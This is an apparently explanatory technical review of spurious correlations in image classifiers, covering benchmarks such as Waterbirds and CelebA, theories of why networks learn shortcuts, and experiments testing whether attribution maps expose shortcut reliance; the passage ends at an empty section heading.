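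Sagawa and colleagues also balanced the validation set, the held-out images that researchers use to choose training settings. They acknowledge that in practice a validation set would usually be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group noisier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Waterbirds with a skewed validation set. It contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points.

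### Hair colour in CelebA

The photographs in CelebA are labeled for many attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used "blond hair" as the class label and "male" as the spurious feature.

| CelebA training images | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| **Share that are blond** | **24%** | **2%** |

On Waterbirds, the background changes the best guess, but on CelebA no rule based on gender alone can beat "never blond", because most women in the dataset aren't blond either. The rule "blond if a woman" gets 22,880 + 66,874 = 89,754 of the 162,770 images right, or 55%, while "never blond" gets 85%.

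Gender can still improve predictions when the hair is ambiguous. Suppose that, for both women and men, hair with a certain appearance is ten times as likely on a blond person as on someone who isn't blond. Before looking at the hair, the odds that a woman in the dataset is blond are 22,880 to 71,629, or about 0.32. Seeing this hair raises the odds to 3.2, a probability of 76%. For a man with identical hair, the odds rise from 0.02 to 0.2, a probability of only 17%. A classifier that maximises average accuracy should therefore label the woman blond and the man not blond, so it will systematically misclassify blond men with ambiguous hair.

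The accuracies of a real classifier fit this account. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the features of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

| Group | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 99.4% |
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 95.1% |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 78.8% |
| Blond men | 180 | 31.1% |

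The classifier gets 95% of non-blond women right, so it hasn't learned the rule "blond if a woman". Non-blond women are also the largest group in the training data, whereas groups that break such a rule are usually minorities. The classifier's bias seems to be mainly against calling men blond.

It is less clear how much of the failure on blond men comes from the correlation with gender. Blond people of either sex make up only 15% of the training images, and the classifier misses 21% of the blond women. The remaining gap of 48 points between blond women and blond men could reflect the correlation, but the training set also has 16 times as many blond women as blond men. Blond men may differ in other ways too, such as having shorter hair that is harder to judge.

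Removing all but about 4,300 non-blond men from the training set could help separate these explanations. All 1,387 blond men would stay in the training set, so 24% of the men would be blond, the same share as among the women, and gender would no longer predict hair colour. Removing non-blond men would also make blond hair more common overall, which could raise accuracy on blond people of both sexes. But if accuracy rose much more for blond men than for blond women, the correlation would be the likely cause.

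Waterbirds also mixes rarity and correlation, since its training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, but researchers can make more by pasting birds onto land backgrounds. They can't do this with CelebA's photographs, so its test set keeps the natural mix and contains only 180 blond men. Sagawa and colleagues report an accuracy of 47.8% for this group, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and even a few wrong labels would noticeably change the score.

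### What ordinary training achieves

Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds to test Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group, and used ERM as the baseline. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained it further on each dataset until it fitted the training images almost perfectly. With ERM, the network reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

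These networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, and the low scores appear only on new images. A network can therefore fit all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still misclassify 40% of the worst test group.

The figures are several years old, and newer papers report a range of ERM baselines. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) gives the mean of three training runs on each dataset. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) starts from a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. Rammohan and colleagues train only a linear classifier on top of DINOv2 vision transformers, which learned from images without labels.

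| Source | Network and training | Waterbirds: worst group (average) | CelebA: worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50, one pass through the data | 6.7% (93.8%) | 25.0% (94.6%) |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% (95.7%) | 37.8% (95.8%) |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50, trained to convergence | 60.0% (97.3%) | 41.1% (94.8%) |
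| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50, settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) |
| *Automated Background Swapping* | ResNet-50, random crops and flips, early stopping | 74.9% (93.6%, plain) | – |
| Luo and colleagues | ERM, mean of three runs | 73.2% (90.8%) | 44.6% (95.5%) |
| *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | CLIP ConvNeXt, fine-tuned | 73.9% (87.5%) | – |
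| Rammohan and colleagues | Small DINOv2 (21 million parameters), linear classifier | 72.7% (88.7%) | 31.1% (94.2%) |
| Rammohan and colleagues | Largest DINOv2 (1.1 billion parameters), linear classifier | 92.8% (97.8%) | – |

By changing only the tuning, Sagawa and colleagues got worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds ranging from 6.7% to 63.7% with the same network and data, while average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. After one pass through the data, the network scored almost the same as the background-only classifier, which averages 95% and gets 0% in the worst group.

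The higher ResNet-50 result in *Automated Background Swapping* is probably partly due to its training recipe. Its networks were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used unaltered ones. *Automated Background Swapping* also used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. If the validation set was the standard balanced one, this criterion favours networks that do well on minority groups, even though it doesn't use group labels.

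Many papers also copy their ERM figures from earlier work. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, quote a worst-group accuracy of 63.3% on Waterbirds, and Rammohan and colleagues quote 72.6% for a ResNet-50. Both figures come with the same average accuracy as the original experiment, 97.3%. Baseline worst-group accuracy can thus vary by more than 12 points without any change in average accuracy, so a new method that beats an old baseline by 10 points may be no better than careful ordinary training.

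Rammohan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose with the size of the pretrained DINOv2 network, from 72.7% for the smallest to 84.0%, 89.3% and 92.8%. Perhaps the larger networks represent the birds in more detail, so the background is less useful to the linear classifier. It's unclear whether the same would happen on CelebA, where the researchers tested only the smallest network.

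### Other datasets with a known correlation

Colored MNIST is a simpler test than Waterbirds. In the five-class version that Garg and colleagues use, each class is a pair of digits, such as 0 and 1, and has its own colour in all but 270 of the 54,000 training images (99.5%). In the test set, colour is unrelated to class, so a classifier that used only colour would be right 20% of the time. Garg and colleagues quote an earlier ERM result of 20.1% average accuracy and 0% accuracy in the worst group. That network seems to have learned the colour and almost nothing about the digits.

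Some skin-lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contain a similar cue that was not added for an experiment. They show coloured patches next to the lesion, left over from how the picture was taken, and these appear mostly beside benign lesions. Garg and colleagues describe a training set with 7,420 benign images with a patch, 9,861 benign images without one and 1,843 malignant images. They quote an AUROC of 0.957 for ERM on all test images and 0.922 on those without patches. The patches make the classifier look somewhat better than it is, but the drop is much smaller than on Colored MNIST.

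This dataset has no separate group for malignant lesions with a patch. Relying on the patch would be most dangerous for these lesions, since the network might classify a cancer as benign. A high score on the existing groups can't rule out this error.

Spawrious uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, jungle and snow. It has two kinds of task:

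- In the one-to-one tasks, each breed appears mostly in its own setting during training, and 10% of the images come from a setting that all breeds share. The test images pair the breeds with different settings.
- In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of settings and the other two breeds share another pair. The test images swap the pairs.

In the many-to-many tasks, the background can't fully determine the label. If the breeds are equally common, a background-only classifier could get at most 50% of the training images right, so the network has to learn something about the dogs. It can still use the background to rule out two breeds, and this will mislead it on every test image. *Automated Background Swapping* reports worst-group accuracies for ERM between 51% and 81% on these tasks, and between 35% and 89% on the one-to-one tasks. The 35% comes from a task labelled "medium",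 while the corresponding "hard" task gives 72%, so difficulty depends on the particular breeds and settings as well as on how often the correlation holds.

### What synthetic images gain and lose

Building the images artificially lets researchers change the strength of the correlation while keeping everything else the same. For example, when *Automated Background Swapping* removed the 240 minority-group images from the Waterbirds training set, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* compared correlations of 95% and 100%, and the worst-group accuracy of its CLIP network fell from 73.9% to 18.7%. Evidently, even a few counterexamples in the training set raise worst-group accuracy a lot. Neither network's accuracy fell to zero, so both still learned something about the birds, even though the background alone is enough to fit the training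 data when the correlation is perfect.

Pasting also avoids most of the differences in size and visibility that complicate comparisons between natural photographs, such as those in CounterAnimals. Some visual differences remain, though, because a brown duck may be harder to see against a forest than against a lake. Part of the accuracy gap could therefore come from poor contrast rather than from the network using the forest as evidence for "landbird".

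The pasted images are also less varied than real photographs, because all their backgrounds come from four types of scene. Some may look unnatural, such as a forest bird in the middle of the ocean with no reflection or matching light. A network that classifies these images well may still fail on birds in other settings, such as a duck in a car park.

Rammohan and colleagues noticed that most birds in Waterbirds are near the centre of the image, which creates another artefact. When they cropped every image to its central part and fitted a linear classifier to the small DINOv2 network's features, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.7%, although the crop needs no information about birds or backgrounds. With the crop, average accuracy was 93.1% on the 58 test images with the most central birds, but 84.5% on the 58 with the least central ones. A method can therefore improve its score on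 Waterbirds partly by favouring the middle of the image.

CelebA avoids the artefacts of pasting, but its spurious feature is part of the same face as the core feature. This affects which remedies work. Rammohan and colleagues also cropped images around the regions where the small DINOv2 network's attention was highest. On Waterbirds these regions tend to contain the bird, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 80.4%. On CelebA they tend to contain the face or lower body instead of the hair, and accuracy on blond men fell from 31.1% to 23.3%.

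## Why do networks learn the spurious feature when the relevant one is present?

A network could fit the Waterbirds training data using only the bird, yet ordinary training produces networks that rely on the background, for two reasons. Early in training, a network picks up whatever lowers the loss fastest. It can also memorise the few images whose background is misleading instead of correcting its rule.

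### What the average loss rewards

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the network predict +1 when its score $f(x)$ is positive. The loss on one image is

$$\ell = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big)$$

The product $y f(x)$ is the image's margin. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the network's confidence.

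A network that gives every image a score of zero has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns a feature that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and is 95% confident in each prediction, the loss falls to 0.20. The network can therefore remove 71% of the loss without using the bird.

When the core feature is hard to read, as with ambiguous hair color in CelebA, using the spurious one can give the best average performance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind, in which relying more on the spurious feature can lower test loss as long as the correlation holds. But this trade-off can't explain shortcuts in tasks where the core feature fully determines the label, because the spurious feature then adds no information.

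### A two-feature example

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a task of this kind that is small enough to work through by hand. In the version below, each image consists of two numbers. The spurious feature $x_s$ equals $y$ in 95% of images and $-y$ in the other 5%, the exceptions. The core feature $x_c$ always equals $0.1y$, so it is never wrong but ten times smaller. The classifier is linear:

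$$f(x) = w_s x_s + w_c x_c$$

Both weights start at zero, and each step of gradient descent uses all the images with a learning rate of 1. An image pulls on the weights with a strength of $1/(1 + e^{\text{margin}})$, which is 0.5 for every image at the start. The first step therefore gives

$$w_s = 0.5 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.45, \qquad w_c = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$$

The core feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its size, or 0.005, which is 90 times smaller than the spurious feature's.

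| Training steps | Contribution of spurious feature | Contribution of core feature | Exceptions classified correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.005 | No |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.03 | No |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | No |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 8.4 | Yes |

The spurious weight levels off a little below 2.9. By then, each exception contributes a gradient about 19 times as large as an ordinary image's and in the opposite direction, but there are 19 times as many ordinary images, so the gradients cancel. All the images push the core weight in the same direction, so it keeps growing, but slowly because the core feature is small. The model classifies the exceptions correctly only after about 2,400 steps.

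The spurious feature still supplies 30% of an ordinary image's score after 10,000 steps and 15% after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for tasks like this one, the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. They also proved that a stronger correlation slows this decline.

With unlimited training, the model in this example would stop relying on the shortcut. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss gradually approaches the max-margin classifier. Here, that classifier uses only the core feature.

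### Memorising the exceptions

The linear classifier above has to learn the core feature because nothing else would fit the exceptions. A network trained on real photographs can also fit them by using details that appear in no other training image.

Suppose the example has 100 images, five of them exceptions, and each image has such a detail, represented by a private feature that equals 1 in that image and 0 in all the others. The max-margin linear classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. Using only the core feature requires a weight of 10, so the sum is $10^2 = 100$. Alternatively, a spurious weight of 1 gives the ordinary images a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. A private weight of size 2 then raises each exception's margin to 1, and the sum is $1^2 + 5 \times 2^2 = 21$.

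The solution with the smallest overall weights uses both features, with the spurious feature contributing 0.74 to an ordinary image's score and the core feature 0.17. It classifies all 100 training images correctly but gets every new exception wrong, because the private weights it learned don't help with a new image. Longer training wouldn't fix this, but more data would. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, there are 50 exceptions to memorise, and the solution with the smallest weights gets 0.66 from the core feature and 0.31 from the spurious one. It then classifies new exceptions correctly.

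More data may not help if the core feature is noisy. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed this case for linear models with far more parameters than training examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority groups, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. In both cases, the number of examples to memorise grows with the amount of data. They proved that if the minority groups are small enough and the spurious feature is clean enough, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group.

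A model can rely on a shortcut even without having more parameters than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was a perfect core feature, another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and ten times larger, and the other 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it was only about 30% accurate on new examples where the shortcut was wrong. It had used the noise inputs to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong.

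Puli and colleagues attribute the learning of spurious features to the loss function. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, and a shortcut is an easy way to enlarge most of them. They proved that a linear model with fewer inputs than examples could use only the core feature in this task if it had to give every training example the same margin, because the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others.

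### What makes a feature easy to learn

The factor of ten in these examples stands for some features being easier to learn than others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. They stacked a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. The images resemble BlockMNIST, except that both halves indicate the label.

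In four convolutional architectures, including a ResNet-50, swapping the vehicles at random between images left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced performance to chance. Yet one of these architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The networks evidently could have learned the vehicles but didn't when a digit was available.

Networks can learn a simple feature instead of more accurate complex ones. In another experiment, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained small networks on data with one simple feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and several complex features that always did. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Without it, they learned the complex features and reached 100%.

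A more recent proof, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), describes how this happens during training in a network with one hidden layer. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input merely correlates with the label. The weights on the third input grow exponentially. Once most examples have large margins, the gradient weakens and the network barely learns the true rule, even when it has enough data to learn that rule without the shortcut. The proof requires the share of minority examples to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share was constant, the paper found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule while retaining the shortcut.

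The training algorithm also affects which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, on artificial data with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature. The network trained with Adam learned more of the core feature and had higher test accuracy.

Size, as well as simplicity, can make a feature easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. This could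 help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

Experiments from 2026 on text classifiers assign each feature a single number, its "feature strength". They covered 37 two-valued properties of text, such as Spanish or English and code or prose, in 663 pairs. During training, the two properties in a pair always coincided. For example, all the code might be in Spanish and all the prose in English. The test passages then separated them, for example with code in English. Using strengths fitted on the other pairs, the difference in strength predicted which property the classifier would follow in 92% of pairs for fully fine-tuned language models and 97% for linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

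This is good evidence that classifiers generalise by the stronger of two correlated features, but a feature's strength isn't fixed. The rankings from the two training methods agreed only moderately. The number of counterexamples added mattered more than their share of the data, as in the private-feature example. The results come from language models, mostly a small one, and the author was about 80% confident that the overall picture is right. Nobody appears to have computed such a ranking for image features like backgrounds and faces.

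### Tests on Waterbirds and CelebA

Hermann and colleagues provide the most direct test of availability on realistic images. They trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the label to varying degrees, while the bird's predictivity stayed at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Making the bird larger or removing patches or colour from the background raised this accuracy. They found a similar oversensitivity on CelebA, although they used "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

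Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured availability differently, by how closely a set of labels matches the patterns a network learns fastest. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels that a pretrained ResNet-18 followed had higher availability than the true labels. However, the researchers identified the labels it followed by inspecting its predictions, so they didn't use the measure to predict the shortcut.

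Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested memorisation by varying model size. They weighted the training images so that every group counted equally, which should discourage shortcuts.

| Dataset and model | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models that fit all training images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-10 of varying width | 25.6% | More than 60% |
| Waterbirds, linear classifier on random combinations of pretrained features | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

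As the models grew, average error fell but error on the minority groups rose. This fits the memorisation account, since a small model can't fit the heavily weighted exceptions one by one and has to find a rule that covers them. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size. Memorisation helps explain why reweighting fails in large networks, but ordinary training produces shortcuts even in models too small to memorise much.

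To test the margin explanation, Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that very large margins no longer lowered it. They tried four such losses and chose the settings using validation images with group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, but the baseline had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over only two runs. When they chose settings without group labels, the CelebA gain was clearer, with worst-group accuracy rising from 57.5% to at least 70.3%.

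These gains show that limiting margins helps, but not why. One of the four losses came from earlier work with a different explanation, that the first feature a network learns leaves too little gradient to learn the others.

### Where the explanations conflict

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. In their linear task, the two features are also equally simple. Memorisation could explain the later stage. The network would learn the easier feature first and then memorise the exceptions, which would leave little loss to drive it to learn the core feature.

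Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in linear models, but the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on the shortcut. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues gave their models only the two features, leaving no other inputs to use for memorising training examples, whereas Puli and colleagues included 298 noise inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether controlling margins eliminates the shortcut. Puli and colleagues proved that equal margins do eliminate it, but their proof assumes that the core feature looks identical in every image of a class. Lim and colleagues allowed images to vary within each cluster, as birds do in photographs. They proved that a linear network can still favour the shortcut when it trains on squared error, a loss that penalises margins that are too large or too small. They also showed that a strong penalty on margins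 leads cross-entropy training to the same solution. Controlling margins should therefore reduce reliance on the background in Waterbirds without necessarily removing it.

Nagarajan and colleagues separated the majority's effect early in training from the effect of memorisation. They made two versions of each ordinary image, one in which an added spurious feature matched the label and one in which it didn't. They then duplicated the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies add nothing new to memorise and leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the course of training. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on that feature, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs. The same experiment could be run on Waterbirds to show how much of the reliance there arises without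 memorisation.

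## Can attribution maps show that a model relies on a spurious feature?

The best-known success of attribution maps involves a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to it, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often in one class than the other, so a network could use it to predict the label. Clark and colleagues describe how these two observations formed a persuasive story that LRP reveals what a network has learned and so exposes its shortcuts.

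Papers on Waterbirds often argue similarly with Grad-CAM. In a typical figure, the map for a network trained with ERM is bright over the water or forest, while the map for a network trained with the proposed remedy, shown for the same bird, is bright over the bird.

Authors usually choose the few pictures in such a figure because they illustrate the point. For example, *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) compares two networks using only Waterbirds pictures that its best network got right and the ordinary network got wrong. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a difference, but it doesn't show how common the difference is. Suppose each network's map centred on the bird in half of the images, independently of the other's. The two networks would be equally good at finding the bird, but in a quarter of the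 5,794 test images, or about 1,450, the best network's map would centre on the bird and the ordinary network's would not. Most birds in Waterbirds are also near the centre of the picture, so a coarse map that favours the centre will seem to have found the bird.

### Known and unknown signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested attribution maps on networks in which they had planted a shortcut. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds. In each case they added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For instance, the tag appeared on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

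Before looking at any attribution maps, they tested whether each network relied on the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They classified a network as spurious if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for any signal and class.

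They scored each map by its structural similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. Structural similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for images that contain the hospital tag. In each cell, the first number is for a network that relies on the tag and the second is for a network that ignores it.

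| Map | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers support the use of maps because the map usually highlights a visible tag when the network relies on it. But the second numbers are nearly as high, so the map also often highlights the tag when the network ignores it. On dog breeds, the input gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the network that ignored the tag. Someone who saw only one of these maps couldn't tell which network it came from.

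A practitioner who doesn't suspect the tag has a harder task, because they may never look at an image that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the tag. Similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods, which is weak on their own scale, and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem, even though the maps from those three methods did differ. An auditor normally has no clean copy of the network to compare with, and the maps of two clean networks that started from different random weights might differ just as much.

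Blurred backgrounds were harder still. All four methods struggled to indicate reliance on the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Only one of two groups knew about the possible spurious signals.

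For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not people knew about the signals. The maps therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. The only group that did reject them, with a median of 2, had both TCAV scores and advance knowledge of the signals.

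### Cats, dogs and a watermark

A map may highlight a watermark because the network learned to use it or because the watermark is conspicuous. The cats-and-dogs experiment of Clark and colleagues separates these two explanations. They used the two training sets from the first section, one with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats and the other with it on half of each, and a third without watermarks.

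As the first section described, networks trained on the 80/20 data used the watermark as a shortcut, unlike those trained on the balanced data. The AUROC of the 80/20 networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label, and to 0.86 on pictures without it. If maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter in the maps of the 80/20 networks than in those of the balanced networks.

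To measure this, the researchers made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark, and drew maps with five methods. These were integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that samples random points between the picture and a baseline) and deconvolution (an early method that passes only positive signals back through the network). If $|a_i|$ is the size of pixel $i$'s score, averaged over the colour channels, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture, the relative importance of the watermark is

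$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

A value of 2 means that watermark pixels received twice the average importance.

The ratio was typically around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whichever data the network had trained on. Across all three training sets, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. In a comparison of the 80/20 networks with the balanced ones, whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also gave the watermark extra importance.

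Including the networks that had never seen a watermark raises the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%. But this doesn't help detect shortcuts, because these networks gave the watermark the most importance of all.

The maps were also inadequate for pictures without watermarks. For an 80/20 network, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat". The watermark was always in the same place in this experiment, so the network could check that one place, but the maps gave it about average importance when it was empty. The same problem occurred with the sheep without a patch in the first section.

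In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used brightness instead of a watermark. They darkened half of the animal photographs in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this set scored 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. With every method except deconvolution, the importance assigned to the lightness channel rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, regardless of what the network had learned.

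They conclude that importance depends mainly on how salient a feature is, for example how bright it is or how sharp its edges are. This would explain the horse classifier's maps whether or not the network used the watermark.

### A useful feature that carries no information

A watermark that doesn't predict the label may also help a network classify images if it acts as a suppressor. Suppressors, introduced in the first section, carry no information about the label but help a model remove noise from other features. A two-pixel example shows how suppressors affect an attribution map.

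Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $d$ be a disturbance that equals −2, 0 or 2, each with the same probability and independently of the label. The first pixel records both, and the second records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A model that uses only the first pixel can reach at most 67% accuracy, because a value of 1 or −1 could come from either class. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ is always right, because the subtraction cancels the disturbance.

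| $y$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f(x)$ | $f(x)$ with $x_2$ set to 0 | $f(x)$ with $d$ removed from both pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The input gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so both are equally bright in a map of absolute values. For the first row, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives scores of 3 and −2, so the second pixel gets 40% of the total importance. These maps are accurate, because the model does use the second pixel, but a viewer who takes brightness as a sign of a shortcut would try to fix a model that is already perfect.

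Setting only the second pixel to zero leads to the same mistake. This flips the predicted label in two of the six rows, which looks like reliance on a spurious feature, but removing the disturbance from both pixels changes none of the predicted labels. In a photograph, $x_1$ could be a spot where the watermark covers the dog and $x_2$ a spot where it covers a plain wall. A fair test therefore has to remove the whole watermark, including the part that covers the dog.

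It's unclear how much suppression took place in the cats-and-dogs networks. If suppression were the main reason for the bright watermarks, the watermarks should have had more importance in networks trained on balanced watermarks than in networks trained without any, but the opposite happened.

### What the watermark experiment leaves open

Clark and colleagues' results are strong evidence against inferring from a single heatmap that a model uses a shortcut, but weaker evidence that attributions contain no information about what a network has learned.

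First, the maps had no signs, because the researchers took absolute values and averaged over the colour channels to capture general importance rather than evidence for a particular class. But the direction of the evidence distinguishes the training sets. In an 80/20 network the watermark should push the score towards "dog", while in a balanced network its positive and negative effects should roughly cancel. A signed total over the watermark might therefore have separated the two groups better.

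With integrated gradients, however, this idea makes the map unnecessary. Because of completeness, the total attribution for the watermarked picture minus the total for the plain one equals the change in the network's score, which we could get by running the network on both pictures.

Second, all five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the 80/20 networks than in the balanced ones, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The figure of 2% to 3% understates the difference a little, because the calculation includes the large variation between pictures with and without a watermark. The training data explain roughly 5% to 10% of the remaining variation. This is too little to judge one picture, but an average over many pictures could detect it, provided there is a clean network to compare with.

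Third, part of the salience effect may come from the choice of baseline. When the researchers reversed the pixel encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, the networks classified equally well. But gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three training sets. These methods' scores grow with a pixel's distance from zero, which is black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one, so a bright watermark scores low when the encoding is reversed. A different baseline might have weakened the effect. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still highlighted the watermark, so the baseline can't explain the whole effect.

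Finally, a high attribution score for a new watermark isn't always an error. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 on pictures with balanced watermarks, so the watermark disturbed their predictions somewhat. A map that highlights it may correctly show what affected the prediction, even though the network never learned to associate the watermark with a class.

The experiment used one type of small convolutional network and the default settings of each method. It didn't test the plain input gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so the figures may not apply to the Grad-CAM maps common in papers on Waterbirds.

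### Better maps and better behaviour

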